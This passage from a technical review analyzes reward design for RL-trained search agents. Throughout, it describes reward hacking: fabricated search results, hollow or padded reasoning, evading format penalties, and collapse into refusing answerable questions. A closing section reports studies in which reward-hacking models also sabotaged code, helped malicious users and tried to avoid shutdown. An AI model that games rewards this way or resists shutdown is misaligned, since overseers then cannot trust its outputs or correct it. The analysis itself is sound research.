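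- Counting how rollouts end would distinguish text cut off at the limit from broken tags and written refusals.
- If the limit is to blame, raising it should bring the answers back.
- If PPO's second network is to blame, the same F1 reward should be stable under REINFORCE.
- If drift is to blame, the distance from the starting model should grow before the answer rate falls.
- Several runs per reward would show how much is chance.

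The success of F1+ doesn't settle the matter, because a penalty for missing answers could help whatever had caused them.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) shows that such records can narrow down the cause of a collapse without fully identifying it. In one run, a coding agent stopped acting, and its average number of turns per task fell from 9 to 1 between steps 17 and 25. The score on held-out tasks fell too, which ruled out a fault in the training score. Software set-up failures never exceeded 1.6% of rollouts during the collapse, so they weren't the cause. But the software that generated the rollouts and the software that trained the model had also begun to assign different probabilities to the same text, and the records could not show whether this was a cause or a result of the collapse.

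### Penalties for not searching, and for searching

F1+ penalizes two omissions, and Xu and colleagues tested the penalties only together. A policy can stop searching but keep answering. This happened in *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), where a search component learned only from a reward for the final answer. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of attempts without a search rose from 0.5% to 100%. The share with a final answer increased to 99.3%, but exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, and then to 19.2% by step 500.

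A penalty for not answering would have had no effect here, though one for not searching might have helped. F1+ has such a penalty, but it applies only when the policy makes no searches, so a single pointless query avoids it. The penalty is also small, since a correct answer without a search still gets a reward of 0.9.

Some trainers have the opposite worry, that the policy will search too much, so they penalize each search. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, tested such a penalty with PPO and an outcome reward combining F1 and a format term. Before step 40, the penalty sped up learning, apparently by discouraging long rollouts that usually failed. Then the policy began to shorten its responses to avoid the penalty, and its performance collapsed after step 100.

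Their remedy was to keep the penalty and add a reward for progress. A separate 3-billion-parameter model estimates the probability f(t) that the rollout will end in a right answer, given everything up to step t. The reward for step t is

log f(t) − log f(t − 1)

A search that doubles the estimated chance of success receives a reward of 0.69, and one that leaves it unchanged receives zero. The intermediate terms cancel over a whole rollout, so the total depends only on the first and last estimates, and the policy can't increase its reward by splitting the same progress into extra searches. In the full method, the penalty starts at the third step and can grow with each further step. With both the reward and the penalty, response length stayed stable and performance kept improving.

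### When silence pays better than an error

Some trainers reward a refusal more than a wrong answer to discourage guessing. Even a small difference can stop a policy from answering. When Zhang and colleagues raised the refusal reward from 0 to 0.05, the policy refused 99.9% of the test questions and got none right.

This behaviour did not maximise the reward. A policy that did would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded 5%, and the same model had reached 49.3% accuracy when refusals earned 0. GRPO's normalisation probably explains the failure. In a group without right answers, a tiny refusal reward has the same effect as a large one, as with the format floor. If the group contains a right answer, a refusal worth 0.05 falls below the average and becomes less likely. The risk of the policy learning to refuse is therefore greatest early in training, when right answers are rare.

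The results after a warm start fit this account. Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 5,000 worked searches by a stronger model, then applied the same kind of reward. With a refusal reward of 0.2, the model refused 23.9% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 64.9%, up from 55.9% with a refusal reward of 0. Overall accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyze a harsher rule that gives 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. An answer with probability q of being right earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, so the best policy answers when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.82 when λ is 4.5. They prove that training can instead drive a policy towards declining every question, including ones it would almost certainly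 get right.

The proof requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average. The decisions for different questions must depend on the same limited set of parameters, so that learning to decline hard questions also lowers the answer rate on easy ones. The policy must also be able to decline during training. Within the class of policies the proof covers, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

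The KL term, which normally holds a policy near its starting model, doesn't prevent the policy from ceasing to answer. Suppose the policy answers with probability p. The reward's push on the parameter that controls p and the KL term's pull back towards the starting model are both proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so both almost vanish once the policy has nearly stopped answering.

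The average reward starts below zero, and its distance from zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. Doubling the training time therefore about halves that distance. Anyone who watches only the reward will see steady improvement, because a policy loses fewer points when it gives fewer answers.

When answers become rare, GRPO changes the confidence threshold for answering. If a group of five contains one answer and four refusals, the answer gets an advantage of +2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. Setting λ to 4.5 is meant to make the policy decline unless it is 82% sure, but these groups train it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

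Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They mixed easy and hard trivia questions so that answering everything would lose points. They required the first token of each response to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. They then tracked 500 easy questions kept out of training.

In all three runs of the smaller model, the median probability of answering these easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In control runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the losses on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones.

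The 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near a probability of 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, reaching a median of 1.0 by about step 7,900, though the mean was only 0.65. There was only one run at this size. The theory allows for such a recovery but predicts it will come very late, and a typical training run would have ended long before then.

This theory doesn't explain the collapse that Xu and colleagues observed. Their F1 reward never went below zero, so answering could not lose points on average, and the theory's first condition was not met.

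### Reporting confidence instead of declining

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline during training. The policy answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is smallest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, the user chooses a threshold and the system withholds any answer whose confidence falls below it.

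The weight α has to exceed 1. If the policy's reported confidence matches its chance q of being right, the expected reward is αq + 1 − q(1 − q), which changes with q at a rate of α − 1 + 2q. With α = 0, this rate is negative whenever q is below 0.5, so on hard questions the policy could raise its expected reward by becoming less accurate and reporting a lower confidence to match. With α above 1, greater accuracy always raises the expected reward.

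With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the share of questions it answered at the chosen threshold rose from 0.47 to about 0.8. The researchers read the model's confidence from its internal state with a small added component, so they haven't shown that the method works when a model states its confidence in words. They also didn't test search agents, or refusals that can come at any point in a response.

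### When declining is the right answer

"I don't know" is more useful to a user than a rollout that breaks off, because the user then knows to look elsewhere. Token F1 scores both as 0 but often gives wrong answers partial credit, so training on it encourages guessing.

Whether a refusal is better than a guess depends on the cost of an error. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else with one that gives refusals 0. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had retrieved documents to read, the results averaged over four test sets were:

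| Reward for a refusal | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 52.2% | 47.7% | about 0% |
| 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The second policy gave 7.8 points fewer right answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. That makes it better for medical questions but probably worse for a trivia quiz.

This policy didn't collapse, although its reward is Che and colleagues' rule with λ = 1. They suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on the training data, especially with retrieved documents. That is plausible for the model in the table, which was right slightly more often than wrong when it answered everything. It is less convincing for a Qwen model tested without documents, which was right only 28.6% of the time under the first reward but still answered about 31% of questions under the second.

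In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) aimed to get as many right answers as possible from models working without documents. Their method, CorVer, gives a reward of 2 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong answer, a refusal or an empty answer. A separate format term adds 1 for a non-empty answer in closed tags and subtracts 1 otherwise. "I don't know" inside the answer tags therefore earns 0, the same as a wrong answer inside them, while an empty answer earns −2.

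They contrast this with KnowRL, an earlier method whose correctness reward gives 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Under that rule, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. After 200 steps, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way refused 26,868 of 40,964 test questions, or 66%. Its average accuracy fell from 28.6% before training to 19.1%. The model knew few of the answers before training, so the reward favored most of these refusals, but the lost accuracy shows that it also refused questions it could have answered.

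A fixed refusal reward ignores how hard a question is. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the model's success rate p on each question beforehand and start from a refusal reward of 1 − p^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, refusing a question that the model gets right half the time earns 0.13, and refusing one it gets right 5% of the time earns 0.45. They lower the reward if the policy refuses more often than expected and raise it if the policy refuses less often. After the warm start, this policy refused 19.2% of questions and had an overall accuracy of 52.9%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 66.2%, compared with 64.9% for the policy with a fixed reward of 0.2, which refused more questions.

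Refusal is easier to define when the policy should rely only on the documents it receives. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, removed the relevant documents from some training questions and made refusal the correct answer to those questions. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way refused 94.6% of unanswerable test questions, up from 62.7%. But it refused 35.9% of questions whose documents did contain the answer, up from 9.9%, and 46.9% when the researchers added irrelevant documents.

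These mistaken refusals fell to 28.2% and 36.3% when training also rewarded reasoning that a ranking model judged more relevant to the question than any single document. Correct refusals fell only to 90.3%.

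## Earning format credit without better answers

A format check ignores the text inside the tags, so a policy can stop doing the work that the format was meant to organise and still earn format credit. Researchers have seen several versions of this in training, and some of their fixes made the policy worse.

### Search results that no search returned

Song and colleagues found that their policy sometimes generated a block of fake "retrieved" documents without first writing a query. A check that only counts opening and closing tags would pass such a rollout, and an answer based on the fake documents would still earn its F1 score.

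To address this, they prohibited the policy from writing documents without a search. Breaking this rule carries the usual format penalty of 2 in the second stage of training. They say their format rules made training more stable, but they don't report how often the policy invented documents before or after the change.

The loss calculation may have made this behaviour harder to remove. The training software uses the document markers to determine which text to leave out of the loss. If it leaves out everything between them, including text the policy invented, a penalty can act only on the words around the invented text. A trainer could avoid this problem by blocking the policy from writing the opening document marker, which only the software needs to write.

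Song and colleagues also saw nonsensical output late in training when they started from a base model and set the KL term to zero. This was a breakdown rather than an exploit, because the output stopped following the format and lost credit.

### Repeated reasoning tags

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, the prompt that required written reasoning led the policy to accumulate reasoning tags, even though the exact-match reward gave no credit for them.

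Xu and colleagues print rollouts from three points in training. Early on, the policy wrote one block of reasoning before its search and one after. Later, when asked about the Jacksonville Jaguars' last playoff appearance, it wrote four blocks before searching, three of which held only "Jacksonville Jaguars", "last playoff appearance" and "2007". After the search it wrote "2017", then an empty block, then the correct answer, 2017. After the collapse, the question was when the first *Curious George* book came out. The policy found a passage giving 1941 and repeated that year in block after block, some of them nested, and the printed text never reaches an answer. (The reference answer was 1939, so 1941 would have scored 0 anyway.)

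Just before the collapse, the number of reasoning tags in a response correlated with its reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Xu and colleagues suggest the policy had learned a shortcut in which more tags went with more reward. But the exact-match reward doesn't depend on the number of tags, so something else must have linked the two. For example, a response that completes a search and gives an answer may contain more tags than one that stops early. PPO would then reinforce everything in the successful response, including the extra tags.

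The correlation could also come from pooling data across training steps. It covers the 10 steps before the collapse according to the main text, but 100 according to the appendix. Over 100 steps, tag counts and rewards could both drift, which would produce a correlation even if they were unrelated within each step.

Dropping the requirement for written reasoning prevented the collapse and also raised average exact match from 0.403 to 0.422 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the smaller one. However, the larger model's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 0.386 to 0.360.

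### The answer in place of the reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, worked on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and wanted to stop two behaviours that earlier research on such questions had reported. In one, the reasoning block contains only the answer: "The most appropriate treatment for the patient's symptoms is Ketotifen eye drops." In the other, the model reasons at length before the block and puts only its conclusion inside. Both kinds of response can include all the required tags and end with the right letter.

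Their reward gives 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. (The formula leaves out right answers in the wrong format.) It then subtracts two penalties:

- For a bare answer, a small model turns the reasoning block into a vector and compares it with vectors for phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the closest match exceeds a threshold, the reward falls by half the similarity score.
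- For reasoning outside the block, the reward falls by a fixed amount if too many words come before the opening tag.

The first penalty looks easy to evade. The program compares the phrases with the whole block, so adding almost any other text to the block would probably lower the similarity. The penalty is also mild, since a right answer with no reasoning still earns at least 0.5, more than a carefully reasoned wrong answer earns.

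They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 exam questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same exams and 200 from the health section of another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. "Violations" is the share of responses that break either rule.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam violations | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
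| Llama, no penalties | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Llama, with penalties | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, no penalties | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, with penalties | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen follow the format. Llama's improvement on the exam questions is small enough that it could be due to chance. On the other benchmark, Llama had more violations and lower accuracy with the penalties than without them.

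These rates are measured with the same rules as the penalties, so a model that had learned to evade the rules would appear to follow the format. A separate comparison across several thresholds shows that the penalty for too much text before the reasoning block mattered, while the penalty for bare answers had almost nothing to correct. Without the penalties, 13% of responses had too much text before the reasoning block and at most 1% gave a bare answer.

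Tarek and Beheshti also asked 15 people to compare responses, and they chose the Llama model trained with penalties over the untrained one more than five times as often as the reverse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the two models also differed in the rest of their training. The untrained model also had the fewest violations on the exam questions.

### Reasoning that shrinks to nothing

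Some policies stop reasoning altogether. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict which of two research ideas had scored better on a benchmark. The reward was 3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one. Including reasoning tags added 0.5 and omitting them subtracted 0.5, and the same bonus and penalty applied to the label "Answer:".

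Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning but kept receiving the format reward. Mule and colleagues then added a penalty for responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the KL term. After that, the model repeated three or four sentences until its response was long enough to avoid the penalty, then gave its prediction.

It worked better to first train the model to imitate 170 explanations from published papers. Its reasoning then stayed coherent during the same reinforcement learning. But with a different algorithm, Dr. GRPO, the reasoning shrank again during training, despite the same preparation. It often ended up as a superficial remark, such as a claim that one idea was "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

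None of this shows in the test scores. The model without the preparation predicted 72.7% of pairs correctly, and both models with it predicted 71.4%. A model that imitated only the final labels, without reasoning, did best at 77.1%. If reasoning doesn't improve the predictions, rewarding correct predictions doesn't train the model to keep reasoning, and a format reward only trains it to keep the tags.

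### Repairs that destroyed accuracy

A penalty aimed at one exploit can do more damage than the exploit. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 reward functions for grade-school arithmetic. They added each one to three fixed rewards for format and correctness and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps. The fixed rewards alone led to an accuracy of 0.438, and the best combination of extra rewards raised it to 0.660. Three of the additions were disasters:

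| Added reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.438 |
| −1 if the reference answer appears in the reasoning, +1 otherwise | 0.055 |
| +5 for a right answer after at most 30 words of reasoning, less after longer reasoning | 0.030 |
| +3 for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, −1 otherwise | 0.094 |

The first penalty was meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning. But correct arithmetic normally ends by stating the answer, so it mostly penalized correct reasoning. The model learned to leave the right number out of its reasoning and then guess the answer.

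This policy, which was right 5.5% of the time, probably didn't even earn more reward than an ordinary one. The fixed rewards are 3 for the right number and −1.5 for a wrong one. In total, a right answer earns 2 if the reasoning contains it, and a wrong answer earns −0.5 if the reasoning doesn't contain the right one. An ordinary policy that shows its work and is right 43.8% of the time would average about 0.60, while this policy would average about −0.25.

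Partial credit narrows that gap. The fixed rewards give 0.9 for a number within 10% of the right one, so a near miss with "clean" reasoning earns 1.9, almost as much as a right answer with its work shown. The penalty may also apply to reasoning that doesn't state the answer. If the program only searches for the string, it will find an answer of 5 in "15" and "2.50", so very short reasoning is the safest way to avoid the penalty.

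Ahmadi and colleagues blame all three failures on strong penalties that apply whether or not the answer is right. That doesn't fit the second failure, where the policy received a bonus only for right answers. It still cut its reasoning to almost nothing and wrote an arbitrary number, and 1,270 of its 1,319 test answers were wrong.

One bad term can also ruin a sum of rewards that would otherwise work. A random draw of five of the 50 rewards included this brevity bonus, and accuracy fell to 0.024 even though the three fixed rewards were still in place.

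Models don't always exploit a reward that can be exploited. The best single addition to the reward gave up to 3 points for writing three or more lines of reasoning, whatever the lines said, and accuracy reached 0.649. The model wrote about six lines on average. Right answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%), so the model doesn't seem to have padded its reasoning with filler.

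### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

The longest account of such a failure in a search agent comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter agent by adjusting a small set of added weights, which is cheaper than changing the whole model. With F1 as the only reward, the agent often answered from memory when it should have searched, or searched and ignored the results. Verma then added four terms for behaviour:

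reward = F1 + B

B = grounding − search cost − repeated queries − malformed calls

Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved passages. Each of the four terms has its own weight. The training library gave the reward program only the text of the rollout and the reference answer, so the program had to work out all four terms from the text. (A policy that invented its own search results might therefore have raised its grounding score, though Verma doesn't report this.)

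B doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. On the Hanover question, a policy could search once, copy George IV's date from a passage, and earn full credit for grounding and economy even though its answer is wrong.

| Step | Training reward | Exact match on test questions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% | grounding improving |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% | 88% grounding, about one query per question |
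| 1,302 | collapse | "bad" | responses too long and cut off |
| 1,416 | second collapse | "bad" | maximum length already doubled |

Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but the table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. Verma also writes that the policy learned to search a lot, while the table shows about one query per question. The table's figure is more plausible, because the reward penalized searches and repeated queries. The policy seems to have learned to search once and copy from what it found.

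Verma calls this the clearest case of reward hacking in the book. It probably is reward hacking, but the timeline doesn't show the five terms of the training reward separately. If F1 on the training questions was also rising, some of the gap between training reward and test accuracy could be ordinary overfitting.

The cause of the final collapse is even less certain. Verma concludes that the structure of the reward was to blame, not length, because the collapse recurred after the limit was doubled. But the second collapse shows only that a higher limit wasn't enough to prevent it. In a later experiment, an agent trained on the same kind of plain-sum reward got worse but did not collapse, so the sum alone doesn't explain the collapse.

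### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's remedy was to multiply the behaviour terms by a gate that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × B

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When F1 is 0, the gate is 0 and behaviour earns nothing. As F1 rises to 1, the gate rises to 0.731. Verma reports that the hacking stopped.

The sigmoid does very little. For F1 between 0 and 1 it only ranges from 0.5 to 0.731, so the gate is close to F1 itself on a smaller scale. It therefore has the same blind spots as F1. For the Hanover question, with the reference "20 June 1837":

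| Answer | F1 | Gate | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 1.00 | 0.731 | 100% |
| 20 June 1838 (wrong) | 0.67 | 0.441 | 60% |
| William IV died on 20 June 1837 | 0.60 | 0.387 | 53% |
| 26 June 1830 (wrong) | 0.33 | 0.194 | 27% |
| 29 January 1820 (wrong) | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0% |

A date with one wrong word sets the gate to 60% of its maximum, higher than a correct answer written as a full sentence does. The gate rewards behaviour when the answer shares words with the reference, although Verma describes it as rewarding behaviour only when the answer is correct.

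Verma prefers this gate to a strict one that is either open or shut, arguing that a smooth function keeps the reward differentiable and the updates stable. That argument fails because policy-gradient methods differentiate the probability of the text the policy wrote and multiply the result by an advantage, which is just a number. They never differentiate the reward. The reward couldn't be smooth in any case, since a three-word answer scored against a three-word reference can only get 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

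A graded gate does give the policy more to learn from when perfect answers are rare. If two rollouts both score 0.67 and only one took its answer from the retrieved passages, the graded gate ranks that one higher, while a gate that opens only at 1 treats them the same. The graded gate also rewards good behaviour even when it leads to a wrong answer.

Group normalisation can undo the gate. Suppose every answer in a group has an F1 of 0.33. The gate multiplies B by 0.194 in every rollout, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor, so the advantages are the same as with no gate. Verma had stopped dividing by the standard deviation in earlier runs of this agent, but anyone who copied the gate into ordinary GRPO would have this problem.

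The gate also covers the penalties, so if F1 is 0, ten repeated searches or a string of malformed calls don't lower the reward, although a trainer would most expect to find them in failed rollouts. For a right answer, the search penalties apply almost in full. If the penalties exceed the grounding bonus by more than 1.37, a right answer even earns less reward than a completely wrong one. Whether this could happen depends on the weights. Gating only the bonus would avoid the problem.

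Verma warns that if F1 is near 0 on almost every rollout, the gate stays shut and the behaviour terms have no effect. The book recommends training on worked examples first, or starting with easier questions.

### Removing one part at a time

Verma tested the design by changing one part at a time. The full version included Clip-Cov, a method for preventing the policy's entropy from collapsing.

| Change | Result |
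|---|---|
| F1 alone, no behaviour terms | collapsed; stopped around step 600 |
| Plain sum, no gate | survived, but got worse |
| Gate, without Clip-Cov | survived, with unsteady scores and worse results on multi-step questions |
| A constant in place of the gate | "worst of the structure ablations" |

Most tests of the individual behaviour terms didn't finish. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory around step 618, Verma paused the run without the search cost around step 250, and the run without the penalty for repeated queries had not started.

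The last row of the table is puzzling. If the change only multiplied B by a constant, the reward was still a plain sum with different weights, and the run should have behaved much like the one in the second row. Either the weights matter a lot, which would undercut Verma's claim that adjusting them only shifts the exploit elsewhere, or the two runs differ by chance.

Verma argues that training on F1 alone collapsed because a single reward pushes the policy in only one direction, and training cannot continue once the policy has learned what it can from that reward. On this account, several rewards are more robust because they are unlikely to run out together. Excess searching may be a simpler explanation. Removing the behaviour terms also removed the penalty for searching, and the agent trained on F1 alone made far more searches than it needed. Long rollouts full of searches are more likely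 to reach the length limit without an answer.

Collapse isn't a general result of training on F1 alone, either, since none of the three F1-only runs of Jayadas and colleagues diverged.

All of this evidence comes from one author, mostly from single runs, and two tests of the same version of the agent disagree. Each used 500 questions per dataset, but their averages were 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma says the conflict is unresolved. The 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in exact match cited as evidence of reward hacking. That fall may still be real if both of its figures came from the same test.

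It is also unclear how good the repaired agent was. Verma reports that it averaged 28.2% on six datasets, compared with 33.9% for the published 3-billion-parameter Search-R1. Two of its scores, 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on Natural Questions, match those Verma reports for a run testing a new description of the search tool. The average may therefore be weak evidence about the gate.

### A gate that needs a perfect answer

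Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, used a stricter gate. They wanted search agents to stop making unnecessary searches. In their first attempt, a fixed penalty for searching made the policy stop making searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250.

In their final method, the reward is F1 plus a search penalty that applies only when F1 is exactly 1. The size of the penalty depends on the question. During training, the policy attempts each question several times with search and several times without:

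- If at least two attempts without search are right, every search costs a fixed amount α.
- If no attempt without search is right but some with search are, only the surplus searches cost α each. A search is surplus if it goes beyond the fewest that any right attempt needed.
- In all other cases, searching is free.

The penalty also stays off for the first stage of training, until the policy's validation score stops improving.

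A wrong date with an F1 of 0.67 leaves this gate shut. But the gate controls only a penalty, so the policy benefits from keeping it shut. Adding one stray word to "20 June 1837" lowers F1 from 1 to 0.86 and avoids the penalty, which raises the total reward whenever the penalty is more than 0.14. With a ten-word reference, the extra word lowers F1 by only 0.05, so a much smaller penalty would be enough to reward padding. Tang and colleagues don't report such padding, and a small α would remove the incentive for it.

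The method did reduce searching. After the penalty took effect, a 3-billion-parameter agent went from about two searches per question to less than one, and its F1 dipped slightly and then held steady. Across seven datasets, it averaged 45.8% accuracy according to a judge, with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 searches for Search-R1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the best competing method was 1.1 points more accurate but used more than twice as many searches (2.19 against 0.97).

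We don't know how much the gate contributed, because they never removed it in their main comparisons. When they applied the penalty from the start of training, with the gate still in place, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. When they used the untrained model's ability to judge which questions needed a search, it fell to 42.8%. Requiring a perfect answer was therefore not enough by itself to stop the policy from searching too little, and delaying the penalty seems to have mattered more.

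### Whether gaming one metric spreads

A policy that pads its answers or repeats empty tags is mostly a nuisance. It would be more worrying if training on such tricks changed the model's behavior in other settings.

In the 2025 paper *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of responses that game the grading of harmless tasks, such as writing poems or simple functions, and trained several models to imitate them. The trained models also gamed other tasks. They chose less knowledgeable graders and, when asked to write their own reward functions, maximized their reward. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1, which also produced answers unrelated to grading, including fantasies about ruling as a dictator and attempts to avoid shutdown.

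Those models learned by imitation, and a policy that finds an exploit during reinforcement learning might behave differently. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

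That last result suggests that the spread depends on whether the model associates the behaviour with breaking rules. Overwriting a test is plainly cheating, but adding a second date to an answer or leaving a reasoning block empty may not resemble anything the model's earlier training text describes as dishonest, so these behaviours may not spread in the same way. The experiments on small search agents measured only answers, searches and tags, so they provide no evidence either way.

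## Replacing word overlap with a model judge

Counting shared words doesn't measure whether two answers mean the same thing. A language model can usually recognize when they do, so some trainers use a second model, the judge, to decide whether each answer agrees with the reference. This corrects many of the errors of word overlap, but an answer's appearance can also affect the judge's decision, which gives the policy a new way to exploit the reward.

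### What a judge receives and returns

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues include a typical judge prompt. The judge receives the question, one or more reference answers and the policy's answer. It returns a brief rationale and a verdict of correct or incorrect, with no partial credit. The prompt instructs the judge to compare the policy's answer with the reference, not to solve the question itself.

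The judge should accept paraphrases, minor typos, converted units and different date formats. It should reject empty answers, hedges such as "maybe", and answers that add a claim conflicting with the reference. If the question asks for several items, the answer must give the same set as the reference.

A judge that followed these rules would accept "20/06/1837" and "William IV died on 20 June 1837" for the Hanover question, although their F1 scores are 0 and 0.60. It would reject "20 June 1838", which has an F1 of 0.67. It would also reject "20 June 1837 or 1838", so listing several candidates would earn no reward. But it would ignore extra text that doesn't contradict the reference, so padding would not lower the reward, as with cover exact match.

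Wan and colleagues compared F1 with a judge's verdicts on 1,176 answers. These are some of the disagreements:

| Reference | Policy's answer | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 0.67 | wrong |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 | wrong |
| 2ℤ (the even integers) | ℤ₂ (the integers modulo 2) | 1.00 | wrong |
| 2 | Second | 0.00 | right |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | 0.00 | right |
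| one person | Autocrat | 0.00 | right |
| 56000 | 56,000 | 0.00 | right |

They don't report how common each kind of error was. The last kind can be fixed without a judge. The SQuAD code deletes the comma and gives "56,000" full marks, so their program probably replaced punctuation with a space.

These errors may matter less for ranking finished systems than for training. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scored its agents with both F1 and a model judge on seven benchmarks. The judge's scores were higher overall because it accepted rephrased answers, but they followed the same trend as F1. Some trainers still use both methods. *SearchGym* (2026), for example, trains search agents on token F1 and tests them with a judge.

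### Training on a judge's verdicts

To compare the two rewards, Wan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a live web search tool and a page-reading tool, with at most ten turns per question. They trained it using GRPO, with a group size of eight, on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They rewarded one version with token F1 and the other with verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, and trained each version three times. They then tested the models on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks. Each model attempted every question four times, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers.

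The judge-trained agents did substantially better, but Wan and colleagues show this only as learning curves, without printing the scores. Their headline result is a rise in average accuracy from 61.40% to 71.07%, which combines four changes:

- They replaced F1 with the judge.
- They replaced GRPO with RLOO, an algorithm that learns only from rollouts by the current version of the policy.
- They used harder and cleaner training questions.
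- They let the finished agent continue after a format error during testing.

The last change raised the score by 1.21 points, from 69.86% to 71.07%. The other three together added 8.46 points. If none of those three lowered the score, the judge contributed at most 8.46 points, and probably much less, since Wan and colleagues also describe a clear gain from RLOO.

The test also favors the judge-trained agents, because a model from the same family as the training judge scored the answers. (The *MASKSEARCH* comparison has a similar problem.) The two Gemini models, Flash-Lite and Flash, agreed on 97.62% of answers. Wan and colleagues examined the 28 disagreements by hand and found Flash-Lite wrong in 15 and Flash wrong in 13, so Flash-Lite was about as reliable as Flash, which cost five times as much. But comparing the two models can't reveal mistakes they both make, and a policy that learned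 to exploit a shared weakness would score well with both.

Two other checks make this less likely. Wan and colleagues read 100 of the test judge's verdicts and largely agreed with them. Training with GPT-5 Nano, a cheap model from a different company, worked about as well as training with Flash-Lite.

### The return of identical rewards

A judge that only marks answers right or wrong gives no partial credit, unlike F1. If it rejects every answer in a group, the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO, just as with exact match. Wan and colleagues found such groups for a considerable fraction of their questions, along with groups in which every answer was right.

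To find more useful questions, they had the policy attempt each one 256 times. They kept those it got right between 2.5% and 50% of the time, or between 2.5% and 10% for a harder dataset, which left 5,512 questions. This helps, but a group of eight attempts will still contain no right answer 82% of the time for a question with a 2.5% success rate, and 43% of the time for one with a 10% success rate.

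A judge can also give partial credit. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains a search agent with a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1, so an incomplete list can earn part of the reward. To discourage answering from memory, the paper gives no reward unless the agent states an explicit final answer and makes at least two successful tool calls, though irrelevant searches would presumably count.

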